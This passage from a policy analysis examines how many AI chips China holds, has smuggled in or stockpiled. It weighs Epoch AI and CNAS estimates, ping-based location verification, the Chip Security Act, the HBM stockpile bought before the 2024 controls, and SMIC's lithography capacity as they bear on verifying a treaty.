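Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the capacity, and neither has produced a trial verdict, so Epoch AI discounts them. It assumes that servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case went to China, and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It also applies a general discount because it expects only about 80 percent of the reporting to be accurate.

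A rough calculation adds three quarters of the Supermicro total, half of Megaspeed's and all of the smaller cases, then takes 80 percent of the sum. The result is about 150,000 H100-equivalents that were actually smuggled into China and detected. Dividing this by the share of smuggling that gets detected gives an estimate of the total smuggled.

| Share detected | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
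|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.5 million |
| 25 percent | 600,000 |
| 80 percent | 190,000 |

The full model gives a median of 530,000, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. The evidence for that rate is thin. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 percent, influenced by rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It argues that this kind of smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, since catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but chip smugglers may be much better or worse at hiding than tax evaders. The public list of cases can't settle this, because it gives no information about the cases missing from it.

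The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. With 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, the total is 120,000. Epoch AI thinks about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so dividing by 0.82 gives about 146,000 chips. The result would be under 10,000 chips with both inputs at the bottom of their ranges and over 2 million with both at the top. These extremes are unlikely, but the estimate for 2024 and 2025 together still has a very wide range, from 230,000 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 700,000.

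Epoch AI combines the two results by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the first method. This gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging makes this range narrower than the range from either method alone, which is justified only if the two methods' errors tend to have different causes. Some do, but both methods depend on journalists, and five cases appear in both sets of evidence.

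Epoch AI is also a little too confident about the lower end, considering it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100-equivalents. If none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, and only $510 million worth of the servers in the Supermicro indictment did, the known cases would add up to about 60,000. The true total would then be below 300,000 if investigators have found more than a fifth of it. This isn't the most likely reading of the evidence, since the indictment says most of the servers were diverted, but it is plausible.

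### Other estimates and direct evidence

Earlier estimates are lower, though well within Epoch AI's range. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one for 2024 at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, did so for 2025.

| Period and unit | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
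| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| Both years, H100-equivalents | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The difference is larger in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers brought in more of the newest chips. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence because they are not independent. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS estimate for 2024 forward, and Epoch AI took its method of counting sellers, and some of the inputs, from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the number of chips a typical seller handles, all three estimates probably have the same error.

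Trade records provide more direct evidence, but of very few chips. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would have contained about 440 chips, or about 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name explicitly and believes the true volume is larger. Its findings support the claim that chips are diverted by several routes but can't confirm a total in the hundreds of thousands.

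For a treaty, the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips matters more than the median. The median, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but it would increase the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China by almost 60 percent. Across the full range of the estimate, China would have between 1.4 and 2.7 million. If an agreement capped China at 2 million, this estimate could not show whether China had complied, even if every fab in Taiwan had reported its output exactly.

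### Following a chip to its next owner

The simplest way to keep counting chips after the first sale is a registry of transfers, like Shavit's directory of chip owners. In 2025, three men faced fraud charges in Singapore over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said he did not know for certain whether Malaysia was their final destination, according to Fortune (2025). With a registry, the police could at least have asked the last listed owner to produce the servers.

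A smuggler won't register the transfer, so a registry also needs random checks like Shavit's. A few checks are enough to detect large losses. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs really had gone missing, an inspector who picked ten at random from an import list would have had a 99 percent chance of picking at least one missing GPU. If only 500 had gone missing, the inspector would have needed to check about 625 for a 90 percent chance of finding one.

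These figures apply only if the owner can't prepare for the visit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because the owner could otherwise rearrange the equipment beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the allegations about replicas in the Supermicro case support the argument. Surprise visits to a Malaysian data center would need Malaysia's cooperation and enough inspectors in the region.

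Location verification would check every chip more often and with less travel. In a 2026 report, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four criteria.

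A ping measures how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to the chip and back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. A chip in Johor, Malaysia, could answer a server in nearby Singapore that quickly. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make a distant chip seem close unless another device in Johor answers for it. To prevent that, each chip needs to sign its replies with a secret key that is very hard to extract.

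A chip that doesn't answer a ping is harder to interpret, because it may be in China but may also be broken, switched off or on a network with no outside connection. Pings can therefore give investigators leads but can't prove diversion by themselves. If Megaspeed's GPUs had been able to answer pings, the most likely sign of trouble would have been that 50,000 of them stopped answering, and someone would still have had to visit the site.

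CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, according to Tavenner. This is strong evidence that pings should come first, if the chips can be made to respond securely. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, particularly for following up on leads. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds that software-only verification looks feasible and fairly cheap in the near future, and suggests combining it with a central chip registry. Investigators could use the registry to see which chips should respond and from where.

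Pings require less of the host state than inspections do, because nobody has to enter the building, but they still depend on its consent. A government that doesn't want its chips located can disconnect them from outside networks. A treaty would therefore have to treat a long lack of response as a violation unless inspectors could go in and find the chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. According to Rehman, that version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips.

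The bill leaves the choice of mechanism open. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possibilities: facility inspections, company statements about where their chips are, and pings. Company statements would add very little, because the buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly signed false documents about who would use the servers and would presumably have falsified a location statement too. The law's value would therefore depend on whether the Commerce Department chose pings or unannounced inspections instead of relying on company statements.

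The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia belongs to the association, but Newsroom America reported that Nvidia representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could meet the requirements. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. CSET's finding that pings are viable is better evidence on feasibility than either side's account of Nvidia's view.

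In early December 2026, Congress was still considering whether to include the bill and two other chip security bills in the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China that committee members wanted in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The defense bill's final text was due later that month.

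### Chips that stay where they are

Even if pings confirmed that every chip was in the right building, a company in another country could be using it. Megaspeed leases capacity to the Chinese technology company Alibaba at many of its sites in Southeast Asia, according to Crypto News Navigator. So the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia found may matter as much as the 50,000 it didn't find. If Alibaba rented 50,000 of them for a year, it could do as much computing in that time as with 50,000 smuggled GPUs of the same model, and the rental wouldn't appear in customs records or factory ledgers.

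Epoch AI notes that in April 2026 such rentals were generally legal under US export controls, subject to rules about end use and blacklisted customers. The US export rule of November 2026 now requires a license in some cases. To enforce the rule, the government has to know who a cloud company's customers are, and that information is in the company's contracts and usage logs.

A treaty would have to decide which country's limit a rented chip counts toward. If it counts toward the country where it runs, Alibaba's work in Johor uses up part of Malaysia's allowance. No one needs to identify the customer, but Malaysia has to be a party to the treaty and let inspectors check what is in its data centers. If the chip counts toward the customer's country, every cloud company has to identify its customers correctly, including those that rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. A Chinese developer could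 divide its work among cloud companies in different countries, each of which would know about only a small part of it.

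## Samsung's memory sales and other stocks built before the rules

A registry or a system of pings can track only the chips that leave the factory after it starts. Chips and components that a state bought earlier are its legacy stock, and buyers who expect a limit have good reason to add to that stock. The best-documented example is the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese companies bought in 2024, shortly before the United States restricted its sale.

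### Seven million stacks before the deadline

On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on HBM exports to China and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied China directly with 11.4 million stacks of HBM, 7 million of them between the announcement and the deadline. Including other suppliers and routes, they estimate a total of 13 million stacks.

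Samsung had spare memory because it had largely failed to get its HBM into Western AI chips. Its Chinese customers passed that memory on to Huawei. They had much more than a month's warning, since US officials and the press had discussed the restrictions for many months.

The timing of the 7 million stacks is less certain than the total. Patel and colleagues place those sales in a one-month gap, but they also write that Samsung exported as much as it could in "that one quarter." At 16 gigabytes per stack and $10 to $20 per gigabyte, 7 million stacks would have cost between $1.1 billion and $2.2 billion. Epoch AI puts the global HBM market at $7.5 billion for that quarter, or about $2.5 billion a month. Samsung could plausibly have sold that much to China over the quarter, but to sell it all in December, it would have had to ship a lot of memory from storage.

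Sources disagree about whether the controls covered HBM2E, an older generation of memory. Patel and colleagues describe the controls as applying only to more advanced memory, while *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes them as covering HBM2E too. The later account makes more sense, because the stockpile was largely HBM2E and buyers would have had little reason to rush to buy memory that was going to stay legal.

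### From stacks to chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight 16-gigabyte memory stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips, the figure Patel and colleagues give. That figure assumes that every chip survives packaging. If 80 percent do, the total falls to 1.3 million. DeepSeek estimates that a 910C has 60 percent of an H100's performance, so those chips would equal about 780,000 H100s in performance.

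Memory is useless without processor dies, and a 910C needs two of them. So the number of chips that somebody can build from stored parts, before packaging losses, is

chips = the smaller of (stacks ÷ 8) and (dies ÷ 2).

The 2.9 million dies that SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei got from TSMC were enough for 1.45 million chips, slightly fewer than there was memory for. But SMIC was making additional dies in China, so memory became the scarcer part.

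Epoch AI has estimated how much of the memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stacks and that 80 percent of packages worked.

| Entry | Stacks |
|---|---|
| China's stock before the controls | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, at four stacks each | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, at eight stacks each | 6.1 million |
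| **Left at the start of 2026** | **2.8 million** |

The remainder would make about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it up during 2026.

That remainder depends on how many chips Huawei made in 2025. Bloomberg's production figures, relayed by IEEE ComSoc, imply only about 300,000 910Cs that year. If that's right, Huawei used 3 million stacks for them instead of 6.1 million, and had 5.9 million left, enough for 590,000 chips. Both calculations leave 2.6 million stacks with other Chinese companies, and nobody has published an account of those.

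By late 2026 Huawei was clearly short of memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a report in The Information that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM. A broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM3E, a newer generation, cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. But Huawei could still have a large stock of HBM2E, because the old 16-gigabyte stacks don't fit its newer Ascend 950DT, which has four memory sites that each need 24 gigabytes.

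*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in November 2026 and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. An outsider trying to estimate the stockpile therefore can't be sure how much of the memory in new Ascends came from it.

### Why notice leads to stockpiling

When a limit on chip sales is coming, chips become more valuable to buyers who expect to be unable to get them later, and sellers gain by delivering before they lose those customers. In December 2024, Samsung and its buyers both wanted delivery before the deadline, and the rules still allowed it.

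A treaty would give states much more time to stockpile chips. Negotiations could take years, and MIRI's draft treaty then gives members 120 days to declare their chips, about four times as long as Samsung's customers had after the announcement. A state that bought an extra 5 percent of the world's 2026 AI chip output during a year of talks would add about 1.65 million H100-equivalents to its stock.

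Components are even easier to store than chips. An HBM stack measures 11 by 11 millimeters and is less than a millimeter thick, so 13 million of them would take up less than two cubic meters without packing. Stored stacks use no electricity and give off no heat, so the satellites and power records that can reveal a large data center would not reveal them. The owner still needs a packaging plant to turn them into chips, which inspectors may find easier to watch than the warehouse. Chinese firms have also stockpiled chipmaking machines.

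### The H200s in Hong Kong

Nvidia built up a large stock of finished chips without anyone intending to hide it. It had roughly 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, which Epoch AI thinks it was holding for China until the United States approved the exports. Epoch estimates that each chip cost about $3,480 to make, so the stock would account for more than a quarter of the $8.8 billion of finished goods in Nvidia's accounts. A reader could not have counted the chips from the accounts, which gave only the dollar value.

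In November 2026 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) carries the Reuters text, and other outlets have repeated the figure, but Reuters is the only original source. Nvidia and the Chinese ministries did not respond to its questions. Some of these chips may be among the 700,000 that Nvidia had in stock a year earlier, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

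An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so the Hong Kong stock is equivalent to about 600,000 H100s. That was 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and more than half of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributed to China.

The obstacle here is Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American chips and has not approved large imports. Several big internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s, and small quantities have reached the mainland by indirect routes. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. The high price suggests most of the stock was still in Hong Kong, since several hundred thousand extra chips on the mainland would probably have pushed it down.

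Export licenses are a poor guide to how many chips China is using or could soon use. In the six months to May 2026, the Commerce Department licensed the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chips to Chinese buyers, according to House committee records described in *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026). There is no public count of how many arrived. Recording every approved chip as Chinese computing capacity would have greatly overstated what was running, but ignoring the chips in Hong Kong would have missed hundreds of thousands that China could install soon after changing its import policy.

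### What a declaration or a ledger could recover

An agreement could begin with a baseline declaration, in which each state lists the chips and components it already has. Other states could compare the list with the sellers' records. Samsung's records should cover the 11.4 million stacks it supplied directly, or 88 percent of Patel and colleagues' total. The remaining 1.6 million came from other suppliers or by other routes, and someone would have to reconstruct those sales separately.

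Sales records can establish how much memory a state received, but they are poor evidence of how much it has used or broken. Suppose Huawei made exactly the 910Bs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's account. If 90 percent of its packages worked, it would have had 3.6 million stacks left at the start of 2026. If it claimed that only 75 percent had worked, it could declare 2.3 million and hide the other 1.35 million, enough for about 150,000 910Cs. MIRI's rule counts broken chips until officials certify their destruction, but it couldn't settle this because nobody was certifying broken memory in 2025. If inspectors asked for the failed packages, Huawei could say it had thrown them away.

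A state could also declare more chips than it has. If it listed 100,000 chips that didn't exist, it could later smuggle in 100,000 real ones and claim they were part of its original stock. Checking the identifiers of a random sample at the start would expose this, if the host state let inspectors in.

Keeping the start date secret would prevent only some of the stockpiling. If the HBM controls had taken effect the day they were announced, China would still have had 6 million stacks, enough for 750,000 910Cs before packaging losses. This assumes that all 7 million of the late stacks left in December. Rumors had already given buyers time to stock up. A treaty's start date would be even harder to conceal, because several governments would have to agree to it and many companies would have to cooperate.

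The parties would do better to set the ledger's start date in the past, so that it covers every AI chip and HBM stack sold since, say, January 2022. Buying chips before the rules took effect would no longer keep them out of the count. The ledger could use records that companies already have, including the archive of die identifiers that Cankaya believes TSMC keeps. The buyer would still have the stock, but inspectors would know roughly how much to ask about.

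The agreement would also have to define which old products count. For example, Reuters reports that three large Chinese internet companies have ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. These cards are weak enough to export to China. If a later treaty counted such cards, they would be a large legacy stock that the buyers had acquired openly.

### How a hidden stock ages

Suppose some of the old stock escapes the baseline. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China, for example, equals about 3 percent of world capacity. If the stock stays the same while the world total grows by a factor g each year, its share after t years is

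share = 3% ÷ gᵗ.

Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023, is for quarterly sales, not the installed total. If sales keep growing at that rate, the installed total will soon grow nearly as fast. Using the 2026 figures given earlier, the installed total would grow from 20 million to about 53 million H100-equivalents, a factor of 2.65.

| What happens to the world total | After one year | After two years |
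|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5 times a year | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Grows 3.3 times a year, the average since 2022 | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Grows by 33 million H100-equivalents a year, the 2026 rate | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Stops growing | 3% | 3% |

The third row starts from the 53 million expected at the end of 2026 and represents an agreement that caps yearly production instead of ending it. The hidden stock's share still falls, but much more slowly than it would without the cap. If an agreement stops production, that share doesn't fall at all, so a bad baseline matters most under the strictest treaties.

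Old chips' share of world capacity shrinks faster for some kinds of work than for others. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips, grew 4.6 times. At that rate, a stock of chips that could do 3 percent of the world's agent work could do about 0.65 percent a year later.

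### The same chips with better algorithms

A share of the world total is the wrong measure if the agreement forbids a particular ability, such as training a model above some skill level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given skill level about sixfold a year.

If that continued, 600,000 hidden H100-equivalents could do as much after one year as 3.6 million could at the start, and as much after two years as 21.6 million, which is more than the world's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Everyone else's chips would benefit equally, so the stock's share would not change, but the owner could train a model that it could not have trained when the agreement began.

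A sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is probably too high an estimate for a world that had stopped making chips. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, and a freeze on chip production would leave them less computing power for that. The owner of a hidden stock of chips would also need access to the new methods, which companies increasingly keep to themselves. But even if efficiency only doubled each year, the same stock could do four times as much after two years.

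Epoch AI also reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Those rates are too high to use here because they measure prices, which also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower margins. Neither of those would make a chip in a warehouse more capable.

### Wear, spare parts and lighter use

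*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training at Meta on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times, and faults in their HBM interrupted it another 72 times. Those 220 faults equal 1.3 percent of the chips, or about 9 percent at an annual rate. The permanent loss was probably smaller, since some GPUs work again after a reset or a repair.

If 9 percent of a hidden stock did fail for good each year, 62 percent would still work after five years. In the first year, wear alone would reduce a 3 percent share of the world total to 2.7 percent, while growth in that total alone would reduce it to 1.2 percent. So in a growing market, the stock becomes unimportant long before it wears out. If production stops, only wear reduces the stock, and its share doesn't fall at all if everyone else's chips fail at the same rate.

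Companies assume shorter lives than this in their accounts because they are estimating when newer machines will be a better deal. In 2025, Amazon began spreading the cost of some servers over five years instead of six because AI technology was changing so fast. A state that can't buy newer machines would keep the old ones, and Google has said that it still makes full use of TPUs that are seven or eight years old.

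The owner can also plan for failures. Keeping 10,000 chips running for three years at a 9 percent annual failure rate takes about 2,700 spares. The owner can take working fans, power supplies and network cards from servers whose GPUs have failed. If wear depends mainly on hours of use, running the chips one week in four might cut failures to a little over 2 percent a year. The reduction would probably be smaller, because repeated heating and cooling strains the solder joints. Chips still in their boxes, like most of the H200s in Hong Kong, have no wear from use.

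### When the stock stops mattering

A stock equal to 3 percent of the market falls below 1 percent after about 14 months if the market keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the agreement is meant to stop one state from overtaking the others, inspectors could reasonably stop looking for that stock after two or three years, as long as nobody adds to it. If production were capped at the 2026 rate, the stock would take a little over three years to fall below 1 percent.

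A hidden stock is a more lasting problem under a fixed national cap. If China were limited to 2 million H100-equivalents, a hidden 600,000 would be an excess of 30 percent, and growth elsewhere would not reduce it. The excess would shrink only if the chips wore out, the cap were raised or a search found them.

With a fixed limit on training, an old stock can matter for as long as the chips work. Even at a steady loss of 9 percent a year, 600,000 H100s would take more than a century to fall to 16, the limit in MIRI's draft. They would presumably wear out sooner, but not soon enough for inspectors to ignore them. Inspectors would have to search for the chips at the start of the agreement, in warehouses and packaging plants as well as data centers, and the host state would have to let them in.

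## China's own production and the machines it depends on

A state with its own fabs can replace chips as they wear out, and no supplier state keeps a record of what those fabs make. Huawei's 2025 chips were still fairly easy to trace from outside, because most of the memory came from Samsung and many of the dies from TSMC. In 2026, Huawei relied far more on dies from SMIC and on Chinese memory.

### How much Huawei made in 2025 and 2026

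Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025, almost exactly the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues had forecast in SemiAnalysis that September. The two figures may not be independent, since Epoch AI takes several of its inputs from SemiAnalysis. Other figures for 2025 are much lower. Patel and colleagues reject a reported total of 200,000, and Bloomberg's figures imply fewer than half as many 910Cs as theirs.

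By peak speed, a 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100, higher than DeepSeek's figure of 0.6. The 805,000 chips come to roughly 580,000 H100-equivalents by this measure. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of what it expects from Nvidia.

| Huawei chip | Number expected in 2026 | Likely source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory, not HBM |
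| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Old Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Both versions of the 950 are about half as fast as an H100, so the 990,000 chips with Chinese memory amount to about 500,000 H100-equivalents. They don't appear in Samsung's sales records or, if SMIC made the dies, in TSMC's.

Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's AI computing capacity, which puts domestic output for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. This is 3 percent of the roughly 33 million the world is adding, but nearly as much as all the capacity Epoch AI attributed to China at the end of 2025. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic products will take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market this year. That share depends heavily on Beijing's import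 policy, because the H200s waiting in Hong Kong have more than half as much capacity as the year's domestic output.

### What the forecast of September 2025 got wrong

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026. They thought the imported HBM would run out by the end of 2025, and that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would then produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They wrote that Huawei could not make even 1 million chips without more foreign memory.

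Patel and colleagues seem to have been about right on Chinese HBM, since Epoch AI estimates there is enough for 240,000 chips. That estimate may be too high, because Downing reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in November. But the imported stock lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected, and Huawei designed half of its 2026 chips to work without HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. Relying on any bottleneck to limit a country's production carries the same risk, because the producer has a strong incentive to design around it.

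The bottleneck depends partly on how CXMT chooses to allocate its wafers. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. They expect 30,000 of 350,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later. They base the 2025 figure mainly on CXMT's filings for its stock market listing, in which ordinary memory accounts for roughly 99 percent of revenue. Those filings describe past sales, so if the government told CXMT to convert more of its lines, outsiders might learn of it only when the chips appeared.

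Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM. An optimistic scenario for Chinese memory gives 12 to 18 million in 2030. The upper figure is close to the world's total computing capacity at the end of 2025.

### What ASML and the other toolmakers can know

SMIC prints its most advanced chips with immersion DUV machines, which put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML has 98.7 percent of the world market for these machines, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. ASML's sales records should list nearly all the immersion machines among them and the fab that received each one.

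ASML also learns about its machines after selling them. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes full-time ASML and Tokyo Electron staff who work at customers' fabs, calibrating machines and replacing parts. These parts include the laser that produces the light, usually supplied by ASML's subsidiary Cymer or by Gigaphoton in Japan. Lasers wear out with use, so replacement records would show roughly how heavily each machine had been run. If a fab declared a machine idle but kept ordering lasers for it, inspectors would have reason to question the declaration.

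The toolmakers' records are much weaker evidence of what a fab makes. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites CSIS's industry sources as saying that two Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, told American suppliers they would use certain equipment only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. The equipment then helped SMIC make 7 nm chips. Most of ASML's engineers in China are local hires, and some are subcontractors. They could tell a treaty body whether a machine was running, but China could make it very risky for them to do so.

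### The most one machine can print

A list of machines gives a ceiling on production. If a machine handles v wafers an hour and runs for h hours a month, and each wafer has to pass through it n times, it can finish at most

wafers per month = v × h ÷ n.

*NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* (de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues, 2016) gives a speed of 275 wafers an hour for the NXT:1980Di, the model that Chinese fabs can still import. A 30-day month has 720 hours. For the number of passes, Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* reports ASML's figure of 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip using DUV, compared with 9 using EUV. DUV needs more steps because its light is too coarse to print the finest patterns at once. According to an analysis of SMIC's process on SemiWiki, an industry forum, each of the lowest two wiring layers takes about four exposures.

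| Assumptions | Wafers a month |
|---|---|
| Runs without a pause, 34 exposures | 5,800 |
| Runs without a pause, 19 exposures | 10,400 |
| Handles 5,000 wafers a day, 34 exposures | 4,400 |

The second row uses a count from Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. That count includes only the difficult layers up to the second metal layer. A fab could print the easier layers on older machines, so 10,400 is the safer upper limit. The third row is closer to how a working fab runs.

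Even the middle figure of 5,800 greatly overstates China's 7 nm capacity when applied to every machine in the country. At that rate, the 180 imported machines could print over a million 7 nm wafers a month if all of them were immersion models. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 a month at the end of 2026. Most of the machines are used for older chips and for memory, which CXMT needs immersion machines to make because it has no EUV.

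More worryingly for an inspector, the same arithmetic in reverse implies that eight machines running nonstop could print 45,000 wafers a month, as could about ten at an ordinary pace. A fab would need other equipment too, but someone who moved ten machines from phone chips or memory to AI chips could double SMIC's advanced output without importing anything.

Outsiders don't agree on SMIC's present capacity either. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* describes a plan to reach 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nm, which implies about 20,000 at the start. It also quotes an estimate by the bank UBS of 30,000 to 50,000 for all of China's production at 28 nm and below, so the 7 nm part must be smaller. About six machines would account for the difference between 20,000 and 45,000 wafers a month.

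### From wafers to AI chips

To get from wafers to chips, an inspector needs the yield and the share of wafers that carry AI dies. Yield falls quickly as dies get larger. If defects are spread evenly over the wafer, the share of good dies is

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimeter and A is the die's area. Epoch AI works through an example in which 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone dies are good. The same defect rate gives a yield of 35 percent for the 400-square-millimeter dies in an Ascend 950 and 18 percent for the 665-square-millimeter dies in a 910C. CSIS's sources put SMIC's yield at 20 percent for fully functional chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) is also pessimistic. It found SMIC's newest process, N+3, good enough for a phone processor but expects low yields for large data center chips.

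About 143 of the 950's dies fit on a wafer, and each chip uses two. Here is how many chips one machine printing 5,800 wafers a month could support, before packaging losses.

| Share of wafers for AI chips | 20% yield | 35% yield | 60% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 8,300 | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| 50 percent | 41,000 | 73,000 | 124,000 |
| 100 percent | 83,000 | 145,000 | 249,000 |

For a single machine whose speed and location are known, the largest figure is 30 times the smallest. At 35 percent yield, one machine devoted entirely to AI chips could print enough dies for 1.7 million chips a year, more than Huawei's expected output for 2026. This is consistent with Patel and colleagues' view that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with less than 10 percent of its capacity.

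Counting lithography machines therefore can't show that China is keeping within a limit near its present production. A count would be useful only if there were very few machines, or if inspectors knew what each one was printing.

### Stockpiled tools and Chinese copies

Chinese companies have had plenty of time to buy machines. The United States usually gives advance notice of new controls on chipmaking tools, and Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt matching controls six months later or not at all. Chinese buyers use the gap to order years' worth of equipment. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. Patel and colleagues cite reports that the fabs they believe Huawei owns could together exceed SMIC's output in 2026. They also think more than $30 billion of imported equipment may have gone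 somewhere other than its declared destination.

Toolmakers can reconstruct the list of imported tools from their own sales records, as Samsung could with its memory, but the list would omit machines that China builds itself. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* identifies it as Shanghai Aishengna, which absorbed engineers from two earlier efforts, Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The company planned about five machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027, while ASML delivers roughly 130 in a typical year. The first machines are for testing at SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

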